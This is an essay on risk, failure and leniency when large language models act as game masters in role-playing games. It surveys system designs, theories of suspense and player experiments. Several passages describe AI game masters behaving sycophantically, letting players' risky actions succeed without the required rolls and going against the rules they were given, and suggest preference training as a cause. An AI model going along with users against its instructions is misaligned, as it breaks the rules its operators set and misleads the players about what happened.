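# Stakes, risk and meaningful failure in fiction and games played with AI

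## How an AI runs a story, and where risk can be lost

In a role-playing game, each player speaks for a character in an invented world, while a game master describes the world, plays its other inhabitants and decides what happens when a player acts. For most of the hobby's history, the game master was a person. Since 2019, programs built on large language models (systems that produce text by predicting what comes next) have also done the job, often for people playing alone. Many players complain that they cannot lose with these programs. Jumps succeed, villains relent, and a wound from one scene is gone in the next. These are separate faults and may have separate causes, so it helps to understand how the programs work before asking how common the faults are.

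### From the Dungeon Master to AI Dungeon

Dungeons & Dragons, first published in 1974, gave the job its best-known form. D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, part of the game's official rules, lists seven roles for the Dungeon Master (the game master), including referee, storyteller and the actor who plays the monsters. Play is a loop in which the Dungeon Master describes a situation, the players say what their characters do, and the Dungeon Master describes the result, calling for a dice roll when something such as a lock or a guard stands in the way. Under the same guidance, the Dungeon Master should treat players impartially and make rulings that keep everyone having fun. These two aims can conflict when a character is one bad roll from death, and the human running the game has to resolve the conflict.

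Early text adventures such as *Zork* replaced the human with a parser. The program recognised a fixed set of commands, and a programmer had written the effect of each one. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Façade* (2005) among the older interactive dramas. *Façade* combined autonomous characters with a drama manager, a component that chooses which part of the story comes next in response to the player. In both designs, authors had worked out in advance most of what could go wrong for the player.

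*AI Dungeon* runs stories without an author's plan. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built it at a hackathon in spring 2019 on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *2019*, from 50 Years of Text Games, describes an early version that gave players menus of near-nonsense. Late that year Walton switched to a larger GPT-2, trained it further on stories from a gamebook site and let players type whatever they liked. Within a week the game had 100,000 players. It did not simulate a world behind the text, so it had no inventory and no logic for movement or combat. Latitude, the company Walton founded to run the game, later released Wayfarer, a model meant to let players fail. Competitors also appeared, including Hidden Door. Bicking (2025) reviewed it at its first public release in August 2025 and found problems that run across the whole genre.

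### One turn of play

Suppose the player types "I leap over the moving train". This example is slightly shortened from one in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which the player also announces a safe landing on the far side. The game is horror, with fragile investigators and rules that state which risky actions need dice.

The first difficulty arises when a player announces that an action, such as a jump, has succeeded. The program has to separate what the character tries from what the player would like to happen, because a narrator that simply continues the player's sentence lets the jump succeed. Bicking (2025) describes a self-built text adventure, *Intra*, that handles this in a separate first step. A prompt rewrites the player's input so that "open the door" becomes an attempt to open the door, and a statement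 that two characters are quarrelling becomes an attempt to provoke a quarrel.

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding whether the action succeeds, fails or needs a roll. Chen and colleagues follow the rulebook in calling for a roll when the outcome is uncertain, failure would matter and the action is not routine. Their instructions to the models add that impossible actions simply fail. The player might therefore get a Jump roll for a slow goods wagon but fail outright with an express at full speed. Under these rules, the player cannot land the jump just by sounding sure of it. Some systems assign this step to a second model. In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads every input alongside the state of the room and the game, then either passes it to the narrating model or rejects it with a reason.

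If a roll decides the outcome, the game needs a way to set the odds and a way to enforce the result. *Intra* has the model decide whether an action is possible and whether it is trivial, work out what success and failure would each look like, and rate the difficulty from very easy to very hard. The prompt then supplies a random roll, which the model may use or override for the sake of the plot. CriticaLLM is stricter in combat, where a 20-sided die determines the outcome.

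The AI then narrates the result, and it can narrate the same result in very different ways. A failed leap can end with a shattered leg on the ballast, or with a tumble into soft grass in front of an admiring porter.

Last, some programs record what changed. A language model has no memory between calls except the text the program sends it, so a character's broken leg stays in the story only if the next prompt mentions it. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*. The first version of their game, ChatRPG, sent the whole conversation back to the model each turn. As the text approached the model's limit, the earliest part was no longer used, and testers found that the game master lost track of items they had just picked up. The second version splits the work between a narrator and an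 "archivist", a second agent that saves characters and places to a database. Berlaimont and colleagues send only a plot summary and the last three phases of play, but they also attach events to squares of the map and reload them when a player comes near, so that a broken object stays broken. A change with no location, such as a broken promise, can't be stored this way. They blame the short prompt for their testers' complaint that the story failed to adapt over the long term.

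### Four forms of softening

Softening is a shift from a stated baseline toward easier success, milder conflict, weaker opponents or temporary consequences. It can happen in four ways during the turn described above.

An AI can introduce *unearned success* when it adjudicates an action or sets the odds. Most obviously, it may let a character make a risky leap without a roll. More subtly, it may call for a roll but set the target so low that failure is very unlikely. Chen and colleagues report that almost all the errors in the models they tested came from allowing risky actions without a roll, rather than from demanding needless rolls.

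*Muted conflict* is a fault in the narration. The prose can remove the sense of threat even when the ruling is strict, and the same can happen in a story without rules.

*Weak opponents* can have strong statistics if the model chooses their actions badly. In CriticaLLM, code sets each enemy's health, armour and accuracy and raises them with the size of the party, but the model decides whom the enemy attacks and whether it heals an ally. An ogre with full health is a weak opponent if it keeps attacking the best-armoured knight, as is a villain who gives up a hostage just because the hero asks politely.

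*Forgotten or undone consequences* appear only as a story continues, though sometimes quickly. In the 2019 transcript that 50 Years of Text Games reprints, the player tries to fly, falls straight down, tries again and flies, all within a single reply. Forgetting counts as softening only when harms fade faster than gains. ChatRPG's first version lost treasure as readily as one would expect it to lose injuries, and a game master that forgets everything equally is unreliable but not lenient. *AI Dungeon* also gave players buttons to undo or regenerate a reply, so the model is not at fault for every lost consequence.

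Since the four can vary independently, a single "difficulty" score would hide the differences between them. For example, a game master could be a strict referee but a timid narrator. Luo and colleagues similarly think that memory and rule-following in game systems need separate tests.

| Form of softening | What one could count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned success | Risky actions that succeed without a roll; odds set for a given task | The rulebook, or experienced game masters ruling on the same actions |
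| Muted conflict | Harm, hostility and threat in the text, for a fixed outcome | Human narration of that same outcome |
| Weak opponents | Damage dealt, choice of targets, unforced surrenders | A human, or simple coded tactics, playing the same enemy |
| Forgotten or undone consequences | Injuries, losses and grudges still in force some turns later | The recorded state, and how long gains last |

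Human game masters do not follow the rules strictly either, so the choice of baseline for judging an AI matters. *Dungeons & Dragons Twitter, YouTube, and Facebook Poll Results* (Mike, 2017), a running archive on the site Sly Flourish, includes an October 2021 poll in which 92% of 1,321 Dungeon Masters were willing to change a monster's hit points after a fight had begun. In an earlier poll of 523, 70% said they regularly both raise and lower hit points, and almost none said they only lower them. Mike notes that the respondents were self-selected, and the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that human game masters intervene in both directions, so a one-sided lean in an AI is more telling than the fact that it bends a rule.

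Players may want rolls altered less often than Dungeon Masters alter them. In *Do you want your DM to fudge?*, a poll on the forum EN World, Skyscraper reports that four in five Dungeon Masters there admit to altering rolls at least sometimes, and then asks people to answer as players. Of 198 votes, 37% were for never and 39% for almost never. So an AI that altered rolls as often as human Dungeon Masters do could still be more lenient than many players would like.

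### Who keeps the dice

The designs above differ in how much they leave to the model. A free-form narrator, like the original *AI Dungeon*, leaves the most, since only the model's text determines what is true. Bicking regards such programs more as collaborative storytelling than as games. In practice, the player uses clichés to steer the plot until success is the only fitting continuation. The player has plenty of freedom but very little to lose, because no facts outside the story can get in the way.

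In a rule-backed system, ordinary code stores some of the facts. *Intra* stores which room the player is in and which doors are locked, and ChatRPG's second version stores health points. The model no longer has to do this arithmetic and bookkeeping, which removes one way an injury can disappear.

It does less to prevent the other forms of softening, because the model still supplies the judgments that the code acts on. When a ChatRPG player swings a sword at a castle guard, the narrating model fills in a form for the combat routine. In Jørgensen and colleagues' worked example, it gives the player a medium chance to hit and high damage, and the trained guard a low chance to hit. The code then applies those entries correctly, and the guard loses 12 of 40 health points and misses the player. One example doesn't prove that the model is biased, but it shows that the model can set odds that favor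 the player even when the dice are fair.

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) restrict the model further in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*. Their model may only propose changes from a short list (move an item, unblock a place, move the player), and code checks each proposal before carrying it out. In one of their two scenarios, a prisoner must solve a riddle to leave a cell. The prompt contained the right answer, yet for two of the eight testers the model accepted a wrong one and the cell opened. The code did not catch the mistake because the proposed change was a legal move. Another error worked against the player. When one tester tried to summon a magic wave by playing a guitar, the model did not propose the change that would have cleared the way. The pilot used two models from 2024 and is far too small to give error rates, but it shows that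 code checks can miss the model's errors of judgment.

Narration can also fail to match the game's record. Luo and colleagues note that a character may mention an item the game never awarded, and that dialogue may not reflect an event the game has stored. The narration can describe a character with 2 of 40 health points walking as if unhurt.

All this control reduces agency, the player's power to take actions that the game can interpret and that alter its course. Berlaimont and colleagues describe a direct conflict between keeping a story coherent and letting players change it. With a stricter list of permitted changes, the game rejects more of the players' good ideas.

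### How an assistant is made

A present-day AI game master usually runs on a general assistant model, which developers build in stages. They start with a base model, which learns only to predict text. 50 Years of Text Games gives the example of an unfinished question offering "chicken or", which the model is likely to complete with "beef" or "fish" because people's sentences tend to continue that way. A base model given a story about a man who jumps at a train will continue it roughly as such stories continue, and in some of them he dies.

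Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, typically ones in which an assistant answers a request well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that responses with high predicted approval become more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, where a computer can verify the answer and reward it. A computer can't verify a scene's tension in that way, though it could check whether a risky jump in a game involved a dice roll.

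These stages might favour leniency. Example responses show an assistant giving people what they ask for. Someone who compares two single replies may well prefer the one in which the plan worked, because any satisfaction from a defeat comes many turns later. But this explanation is a guess until somebody compares models before and after each stage.

The suspected result is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of truth or of the rules it was given. Berlaimont and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of language models that a game master program must withstand. Chen and colleagues suggest that it explains the leniency they measured, because models built to please treat a player's move as a writing prompt to accommodate when they should rule on it. Their experiment tests finished assistants, so it cannot show which stage of training produced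 the leniency.

It is unclear whether sycophancy explains these rescues, for two reasons. First, the flight that failed and then succeeded came from GPT-2 in 2019, a text predictor with extra training on gamebooks and no preference training in the modern sense. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can undo a failure without having learned to please anyone. Second, some players ask for a merciless game. A purely sycophantic game master would comply and kill the character. If it keeps rescuing the character anyway, something other than sycophancy must be the cause, perhaps a trained preference for gentle stories or a safety rule about violence.

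## Why players value the chance of failure: theories and experiments

Softening is a fault only if players want to be at risk. Many seem to, since people spend hours on games that repeatedly defeat them. Philosophers, game designers and economists have offered several explanations for this, which imply different answers about what a player loses when a game master rescues them.

### Choosing the harder way

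The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts clubs and bunkers because there is no golf without them. Similarly, someone role-playing with a language model can always type that the hero leaps and lands safely on the train. That produces a story with a successful leap, but a player who wants to make the leap within the game needs a game master who might rule that the hero misses.

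The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) by distinguishing two reasons for trying to win. Achievement players want the win itself, while striving players adopt the goal of winning so that they can have the struggle. In Twister, falling over is the best part, but it is only funny if everyone is really trying to stay up. A striving player can therefore want each leap to succeed and still be bored by a game in which they all do.

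In *The Art of Failure* (2013), the game scholar Jesper Juul finds it paradoxical that people generally want to feel competent, yet choose to play games in which they are nearly certain to fail. In a passage that Salon (2013) printed, Juul recalls finishing the main mode of *Meteos* without failing once, getting angry, and not touching the game again for more than a year. Audiences of tragedy also seek out painful experiences, but they are not responsible for what happens on stage. Filmmaker Magazine's *Game Engine* uses *Othello* to make this contrast. A spectator may feel horror at Desdemona's death but has no reason to feel guilty about it, whereas failure in a game is the player's own.

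An earlier essay, *Fear of Failing?* (Juul, 2009), offers a resolution to the paradox by suggesting that players judge a game from two positions. Inside the game they want to win, but they also judge from outside whether it offers enough challenge and variety, and find uninterrupted success dull. They sincerely want both success and challenge. Right after a character's failed leap, a player would probably wish it had succeeded, but might be proudest of the character's broken leg when describing the campaign to a friend a month later.

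Greg Costikyan, a game designer, argued in *Uncertainty in Games* (2013) that uncertainty is what holds a player's interest. The sources he lists include dice, hidden information, other people's plans and curiosity about where a story is going. So a story whose hero cannot die might still be uncertain enough to enjoy, but the player has to feel that uncertainty. *Mastering uncertainty* separates external uncertainty, which comes from things like dice and card decks and can be expressed as probabilities, from felt uncertainty, which is the player's conscious experience. Even if a program rolls fair dice, a player who has stopped worrying about the rolls can feel no uncertainty.

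Agency is another reason to want failure to be possible. *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, by Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, adopts Janet Murray's definition of agency as the satisfaction of taking meaningful action and seeing the results of one's choices. If every choice leads to the same good result, players see little effect from choosing. Noah Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues put more emphasis on the program. In Fendt and colleagues' summary of their view, agency occurs when the actions players desire are among those the game's underlying computational model supports. An AI game master may therefore give players less agency than it appears to. It accepts nearly any action a player can describe, but if it narrates free-form, it may have no underlying model to make a clever plan work better than a silly one.

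### Measuring suspense

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, put uncertainty into a form that allows one to calculate what a rescue costs. They model an audience that assigns a probability to each possible outcome and revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule as information arrives. Suspense depends on how far the probabilities are likely to move next. Surprise depends on how far they have just moved. If $\mu_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the audience gives to outcome $\theta$ at time $t$, suspense at that time is

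$$u\left(E_t\sum_\theta\big(\mu_{t+1}(\theta)-\mu_t(\theta)\big)^2\right)$$

Here $E_t$ is the average over what the audience might learn next, and $u$ is an increasing function that flattens as its input grows. In the baseline version, $u$ is the square root, which makes suspense a standard deviation.

Take a leap that succeeds with probability $p$. Before the roll, the player's belief in success is $p$. Afterwards it is 1 (with probability $p$) or 0 (with probability $1-p$). The expected squared change is

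$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 for an even chance of success and 0.09 for a 90% chance. It is 0 once the player knows that the game master will always arrange a rescue, because no roll can then change the player's belief about the ending. The full formula also counts belief in failure, which doubles each figure but doesn't change their ratio. Suspense is the square root of the result, so the 90% leap has 60% of the suspense of the even one.

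Partial leniency also reduces suspense more than one might expect. Suppose the dice give an even chance, but the player has learned that the game master rescues the hero four times out of five when a roll fails. The hero's overall chance of survival is then 0.9. A good roll raises the player's belief in survival from 0.9 to 1, and a bad roll lowers it only to 0.8. The roll therefore produces a variance in belief of 0.01, one twenty-fifth of its value under a strict referee. Some suspense returns after a bad roll, but it is about whether the game master will relent, and the dice hardly affect the outcome.

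A story can create more suspense than a single coin flip by resolving the same uncertainty gradually. The opening odds fix the total variance, and because $u$ flattens out, dividing that variance into smaller steps produces more suspense overall. If $u$ is the square root, an even chance resolved in one roll gives suspense of 0.5. The same uncertainty spread equally over four exchanges gives 0.25 each time, or 1 in total. Ely and colleagues find that the most suspenseful schedule keeps the outcome open until the last period, with plot twists that become larger and less likely as the end approaches.

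Suspense also requires the audience to care about the outcome. Ely and colleagues note that there is little suspense when people have nothing at stake, and that stakes can be too high for entertainment, as when someone awaits the result of surgery. In one extension of the model, they give some outcomes more weight than others. For a role-playing game, this means there can be suspense even when the hero is sure to survive, as long as the hero might still lose a friend, a reputation or a hand.

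The player must also believe that the game master will follow through. Ely and colleagues discuss John Geanakoplos's earlier work on someone who wants to surprise a prisoner with the date of a hanging. Surprise is impossible in equilibrium unless that person can commit to a plan in advance, because the prisoner can reason about what the person will want to do. A game master who decides after each roll whether to honour it has a similar problem, because the player learns the game master's preferences and uses them to predict the outcome. The game master can commit by rolling in the open or having code apply the result.

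The model describes people who watch events, but players also cause them, so it leaves out any pleasure that comes from acting. It has some experimental support as an account of watching and waiting. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment with a task based on blackjack, which let the researchers vary how suspense developed. Participants' responses confirmed that the model helps explain suspense.

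### Close games and easy games

Most experiments on losing use short games of skill without much story, so they bear on role-playing only indirectly. They also disagree.

Juul and the company Gamelab built a small game in which the player steers a growing snake around opponents through four levels, with three lives. Eighty-five people played it online, 73 of them male. Players who lost some lives but still finished rated the game highest, above those who finished without losing any. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and nobody assigned players to fail or succeed, so skilled players may just have found this game too simple. When asked how they could tell that a game was too easy, 27% of players gave answers about not having to rethink their strategy, and only 6% mentioned the lack of failure itself. Juul concludes that failure adds content because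 it makes players notice parts of the game they would otherwise have overlooked.

*Enjoying the possibility of defeat* (Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal, 2015) reports experiments that controlled how close games were. Jarrett describes the method in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win* (2015). Seventy-two undergraduates played a sword-fighting game on a Wii, believing that they were playing against the console. Their opponent was actually a well-practised researcher hidden nearby, who controlled how close each game was. The students felt most competent when they were far ahead and felt the most suspense when scores were close. They enjoyed themselves most when slightly ahead. In a second study, a different group won one game easily and another narrowly, twice each. When the researchers offered one more round, 69% picked the game they had barely won. Those who picked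 the game they had won easily tended to have worried more about performing well.

Everyone in that second study won every time, so it is evidence that players like the possibility of losing, but it provides little evidence about losing itself. It also shows that hidden manipulation can produce the suspense as long as nobody notices it.

Two other experiments offer less support for making games harsher. In *Player Performance, Satisfaction, and Video Game Enjoyment*, Klimmt, Blake and colleagues had 74 male students with experience of shooting games play *Unreal Tournament 2* for ten minutes at one of three difficulty levels. They expected the middle level to be the most fun, in line with flow theory, which holds that people become most absorbed when a task matches their skill. Players at the easy level clearly enjoyed the game most, even though they knew it was easy.

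Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, adjusted difficulty to each person. They wrote a board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, with an AI opponent that simulates many continuations and picks moves likely to lead to a chosen final score. Depending on the group, the opponent aimed to lose by 15 points, draw or win by 15. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and analysed 311 participants. Neither enjoyment nor the share of people who chose to play again after the paid part differed significantly between groups.

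| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klimmt and colleagues: deaths of the player's character | 1.7 | 15.1 | 25.7 |
| Klimmt and colleagues: enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 4.29 | 3.84 | 3.53 |
| Cutting and colleagues: players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Cutting and colleagues: enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Cutting and colleagues: chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

*Objective Difficulty-Skill Balance Impacts Perceived Balance but Not Behaviour* (2023), a second preregistered study with a similar game and 309 players, also found that difficulty changed how balanced the game felt to players but not what they did.

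These results weaken the claim that players need a balanced challenge, but they do not show that players need protection from failure. In the hard version of *Explorers vs Owls*, 94% of people lost, and the researchers detected no resulting drop in enjoyment.

Playing time may explain part of the disagreement. Klimmt and colleagues think that people starting an unfamiliar game depend on visible success, and that easy wins become less enjoyable once they know the game well enough to judge their own play. They suggest that eight more hours with the same game might have reversed the pattern. Participants in the board game study played only two full matches of two or three minutes each. The opponent also adapted to any improvement, so players couldn't see themselves getting better. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) argue that enjoyment follows learning, and they give this hidden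 progress as a reason for the null result. If they are right, an AI game master that keeps adjusting the world to suit the player may remove the pleasure of seeing oneself improve, which doesn't depend on danger.

Brändle and colleagues studied ratings of player-made levels in three commercial games: the puzzle game *Robozzle*, the racing game *Trackmania* and *Super Mario Maker*. Each game had between 376,341 and 795,313 votes. Players rated levels of medium difficulty highest in all three. In *Super Mario Maker*, where the researchers calculated difficulty from more than 32 million attempts, players also preferred very easy levels to slightly harder ones. The researchers suggest that this may be because people enjoy succeeding even without a challenge. The players chose their own levels, but the data cover real play on a much larger scale than laboratory experiments can.

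### Pleasure in things going wrong

Ratings collected at the end of a game can miss what players feel at the moment of failure. In *The Psychophysiology of Video Gaming*, Ravaja, Saari and colleagues measured facial muscle activity, heartbeat and skin conductance while people played a monkey-themed bowling game. Some events that should have been unpleasant drew positive facial responses, provided that the player had taken an active part in them. Juul reports that players reacted positively when they fell off the edge of the playing field but negatively when they watched the replay. A slapstick fall has little consequence, and a smile may only mean that it looked funny. Still, the contrast suggests that players enjoy failing more than watching themselves fail, which is a reason for a game master to let them cause their own disasters.

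Sadness in games is a different matter, because players sometimes value losses they could not have prevented. Bopp, Mekler and Opwis (2016), in *Negative emotion, positive experience?*, analysed 121 players' accounts of emotionally moving moments. Sukumar (2017) picks out one player who had no choice but to bury a brother and found the experience vivid and highly emotional. Losing control can deepen a scene in this way, but Sukumar adds that losing too much erodes the enjoyment players get from autonomy. A game master can therefore kill a beloved character without rolling dice and still please the player. This is tragedy in the ordinary literary sense, but it may not give the player any chance to fail.

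People who describe their most moving moments will leave out the sad scenes that did not move them. Such feelings are also hard to produce on demand. Vornhagen tried to evoke emotional challenge in an experiment for a doctoral thesis, but most of the results were non-significant, and there were signs that the manipulation had not worked reliably.

### Consequences that only look real

If players respond to what they believe, a game master might be able to make choices seem to have consequences without giving them any. Fendt and colleagues tested this with a text adventure about Stump Junkman, a monster slayer searching for a king's crown. The player makes six choices, two of which change the path of the story in the first version. The second version follows a single path but describes each choice right after the player makes it. The third version gives only a minimal response, so whichever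 weapon the player picks, the player reads only that Stump grabs it and leaves.

The researchers compared 52 people who had followed the relevant path in the branching version with 54 in the second version and 44 in the third. The branching story and the single path with descriptions did not differ significantly on four of five questions about agency. The branching version scored higher on the fifth and most direct question, whether different choices would have changed the story.

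This is encouraging evidence for an illusion of agency, but it is weaker than it first looks. A non-significant difference in groups of about 50 doesn't establish that the two versions felt the same. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 32 of the 52 readers of the branching story and 7 of the 54 readers of the second version. The researchers also could not confirm their explanation. They expected the descriptions to raise agency above the third version's level, but this happened on only one of the five questions.

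Participants also played only once. Someone who replays the story and picks the mountains instead of the forest will arrive at the same blocked path. Players of AI stories can easily discover this, because many programs let them undo a turn and try something else.

In every version, some choices, such as whether to free a captive orc, felt more important than others, such as which weapon to choose. Fendt and colleagues thought this might be because the important choices threatened worse consequences for failure or because they seemed to lead to different stories. *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices* (Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues, 2014) tested the second idea with 88 players of a new text adventure. Players reported more agency when the options led to different situations, such as staying to nurse a wounded guard or chasing the intruder, than when they were two ways to do the same thing,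 such as throwing a lamp at the intruder or hitting him with it. The experiment didn't test severity of failure, so it doesn't show whether stakes alone raise the sense of agency.

Hwang, Johnson-Bey and colleagues (2025) came closer to removing failure altogether in *Clicking some of the silly options*, which compares two versions of *Academical*, a game that teaches research ethics through dialogue. The older version has short scenes that end quickly in success or failure. The newer one offers more options, which a program chooses from a pool of written material, and sends players back to anything they missed, so they cannot clearly fail. Half of its 22 players complained of going in loops. None of the 28 players of the older version did, although 7 of them found it too simple. The versions differed in many ways, and only 22 of the 69 people recruited for the newer one finished, so one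 can't attribute the complaints to the lack of failure alone. They do resemble what one would expect from Murray's definition, because players had plenty of choices but could not tell whether they were making progress.

Dice fudging, the practice of secretly changing a roll, relies on the same kind of illusion. In the suspense formula, only the player's belief counts, so a rescue the player never suspects does not reduce suspense. Yet most voters in the EN World poll wanted little or no fudging. They may expect to notice it eventually and then doubt every later roll. Or they may care about what really happened, as Suits and Nguyen's work would suggest. If the game master secretly removes half of a dragon's hit points, a player who wanted to beat the dragon hasn't really done so, even if they enjoyed the evening.

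### Playing without the wish to lose

Plenty of play doesn't need failure. After a bad day, someone may want to spend an hour as a wizard whom everybody admires, and a game master who insists on breaking the wizard's leg has misread the request. Success is enjoyable in itself. In *The pleasures of success*, 213 people played a jumping game, and those who performed better, and who felt more effective, enjoyed it more. In the study by Abuhamdeh and colleagues, even among students who had tried both narrow and easy wins, almost a third went back to the easy one.

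The history of commercial games also suggests that players value the chance of failure. Early arcade and home games often made players start again from the beginning. Juul recounts that from the mid-1980s many home games let players save their progress or restart at the latest level, so they could still fail but lost less progress when they did. The casual game *Shopmania* shows that developers can go too far in protecting players from failure. Its designers had followed the usual advice to spare players the frustration of losing a level, and testers mistook the first seven or eight levels for a tutorial and asked to skip it.

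A more basic objection is that authors aren't trying to overcome anything. A person who writes a romance with a model's help and decides that the rival will apologise has made a creative decision, so it makes no sense to call the apology unearned. By Suits's definition this person isn't playing a game, but that is only a point about words, not a reason to add dice. It is hard for a program to distinguish players from authors, because both type the same kinds of sentences into the same box, and one person may switch from player to author mid-scene.

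Tabletop designers also use a technique called failing forward, in which a failed roll makes the situation worse but the story continues. For example, a thief opens the lock, but a guard hears the click. This avoids both rescuing the player from failure and leaving them to roll again after nothing happens. The technique suits a language model, which can always invent a complication.

Failing forward preserves stakes only if the complication is unwelcome and lasts. The player is now uncertain about what the hero will lose in the attempt rather than whether the hero will survive, and the formula applies to the letters just as it did to the hero's life. If the satchel turns up in the next carriage, the game master has still rescued the player, only slightly later.

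Players don't always take to the technique. Jackson-Ellery (2026), in *Genre Police*, describes running *Masks*, a game about teenage superheroes. When a hero takes a hit, the player ticks a box for an emotional state, which hampers the hero but also suggests how to play the next scene. The designers offer drama in exchange for the penalty, but Jackson-Ellery's players rushed to clear the boxes as if they were repairing damage. None of them let a character stay frightened for a session or two to see what would happen.

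### When players accept a loss

Players are more willing to accept a failure that they can trace to themselves. Those who explained their failure with "I made a mistake" rated the snake game higher than those who said it was too hard (p < 0.016). Juul had expected players to prefer games in which many small errors add up and no single one is clearly to blame. The direction of cause is uncertain, since someone who already dislikes a game may be quicker to call it too hard. Too few players blamed bad luck to allow a comparison, a gap that matters because luck decides so much in role-playing games. An AI game master can also cause failures that players can't trace to themselves. If a character falls to his death because the model failed to account for the rope he was carrying, the player has made no mistake and has nothing to do differently next time.

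Fairness depends heavily on warning the player. Creators in *Super Mario Maker* label their levels by difficulty, and Brändle and colleagues found that ratings were highest where the label matched how often players actually finished. Levels that were harder or easier than their label were rated lower. A game master can give a similar warning by describing the danger before asking for a decision. A player who jumps after hearing that the train is an express at full speed has little reason to call the fall arbitrary.

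Recoverability concerns how much a player loses by failing. Juul (2010), in *In Search of Lost Time*, argues that once games began to offer unlimited retries, the time a player loses became a better measure of difficulty than the number of failures. Designers can let players fail more often while reducing the time lost to each failure, or do the reverse. Whitman Wire contrasts *Super Meat Boy*, where the player fails constantly and loses almost nothing, with *Spelunky* and *Brogue*, where the player fails once per game and has to start again from the beginning.

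Permanent death is at the severe end of this range, and role-playing games had it early. In the first forms of Dungeons & Dragons, a fatal mistake meant making a new character unless the Dungeon Master was lenient, according to a boundary 2 online essay on the punishing *Dark Souls II*. The essay attributes to those early games an "existential dread" that few of their imitators have kept. In *DayZ*, an online survival game, a player who dies also loses the character and everything it was carrying, so meeting a stranger on the road can be frightening before either person has raised a weapon. Harsh penalties can also drive people away, and the boundary 2 online essay notes that *Dark Souls II* alienated players who weren't used to such demands.

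Death may matter much more or much less in an AI story than in these games. Unlike a *Spelunky* explorer, a character with months of shared history is irreplaceable. But if a button regenerates the last reply, dying sets the player back only a few seconds. Players will probably press it even if they would enjoy the story more without it. Juul cites the designer David Jaffe's opinion that players take the easiest route available, and concludes that people playing alone seldom seek extra difficulty when the game doesn't require it.

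Consent may matter as much as any of these, since people seem to find the same challenge more attractive when they have chosen it. Cutting and colleagues review two large studies of an online maths game. In the first, people played longer the easier the game was. The second found the same when the program set the difficulty without telling players, but those who chose the difficulty themselves played longest at a medium setting.

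Choosing a role-playing game is one way for players to agree on what can happen to their characters. Jackson-Ellery writes that *Call of Cthulhu* players should understand that their characters losing their minds is part of the experience, while a Dungeons & Dragons campaign promises a rise to greatness against the odds. Even then, Jackson-Ellery doubts whether players would enjoy *The Black Madonna*, an exceptionally cruel campaign for the horror game *Kult*, because some may identify too closely with their characters to enjoy watching them fall apart. A general-purpose AI game master often starts without such an agreement. For example, a player may type a sentence about a knight and a castle without indicating whether the knight can die.

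## Studies of people playing with AI game masters

The experiments on suspense and difficulty used conventional games, in which a player could clearly win or lose. Researchers have also asked people to play with language models and report on the experience. Most were evaluating systems they had built, so they measured enjoyment, coherence and ease of use, and learned about risk only in passing. None of the studies described here varied players' chances of failing, or made failure permanent for some and temporary for others. Their evidence on leniency comes from a few questionnaire items, players' remarks and the researchers' own trial games.

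### A strict judge and few consequences

If AI game masters are too lenient, one possible remedy is a second model that can overrule the player, like the judge in CriticaLLM. Berlaimont and colleagues' system runs a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons in which a party explores three rooms and fights a boss in the last. The game ends when the boss or the party dies.

Nine experienced role-players, all volunteers, tried the system and answered a questionnaire. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

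| Question | No | Rather no | Rather yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did your choices have an impact? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Were there interesting surprises or twists? | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Did the game master understand your intent? | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Did enemies choose credible actions? | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Did the judge reject an action of yours? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Were the rejections legitimate? | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
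| Were the checks easy to bypass? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Did the checks help immersion? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The judge rejected at least one action from every player, and most players thought the rejections were fair and good for immersion. But this strictness did not give most players a sense of consequence. Two thirds answered "no" or "rather no" when asked whether their choices had an impact, and 77.8% answered "rather no" when asked about interesting surprises.

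One likely reason is that a rejection has no consequences in the story, while a failed attempt leaves the character worse off, perhaps hurt or overheard by a guard. When the judge rejects an action, it stops the action before it enters the story and explains why, and the player can type something else. Old text adventures did much the same when a player typed a command the parser didn't know.

Other parts of the system may also explain the low scores. Five of the nine players thought the game master misread what they were trying to do, which would make it harder for their choices to matter. The plots were also rather similar. Berlaimont and colleagues had each model write 200 plots with the same theme and main characters, then scored how similar the texts were in meaning. The average was above 0.7 for every model, where 1 is the maximum. Some similarity is inevitable when the theme and main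 characters are fixed, but plots this similar would not help a player who wants a twist.

All nine players found the enemies' choices credible, which is mild evidence that the enemies weren't weak opponents. But an enemy can behave credibly without being dangerous, and the paper does not report how many characters died. No group played without the judge, so the survey can't show what the judge changed.

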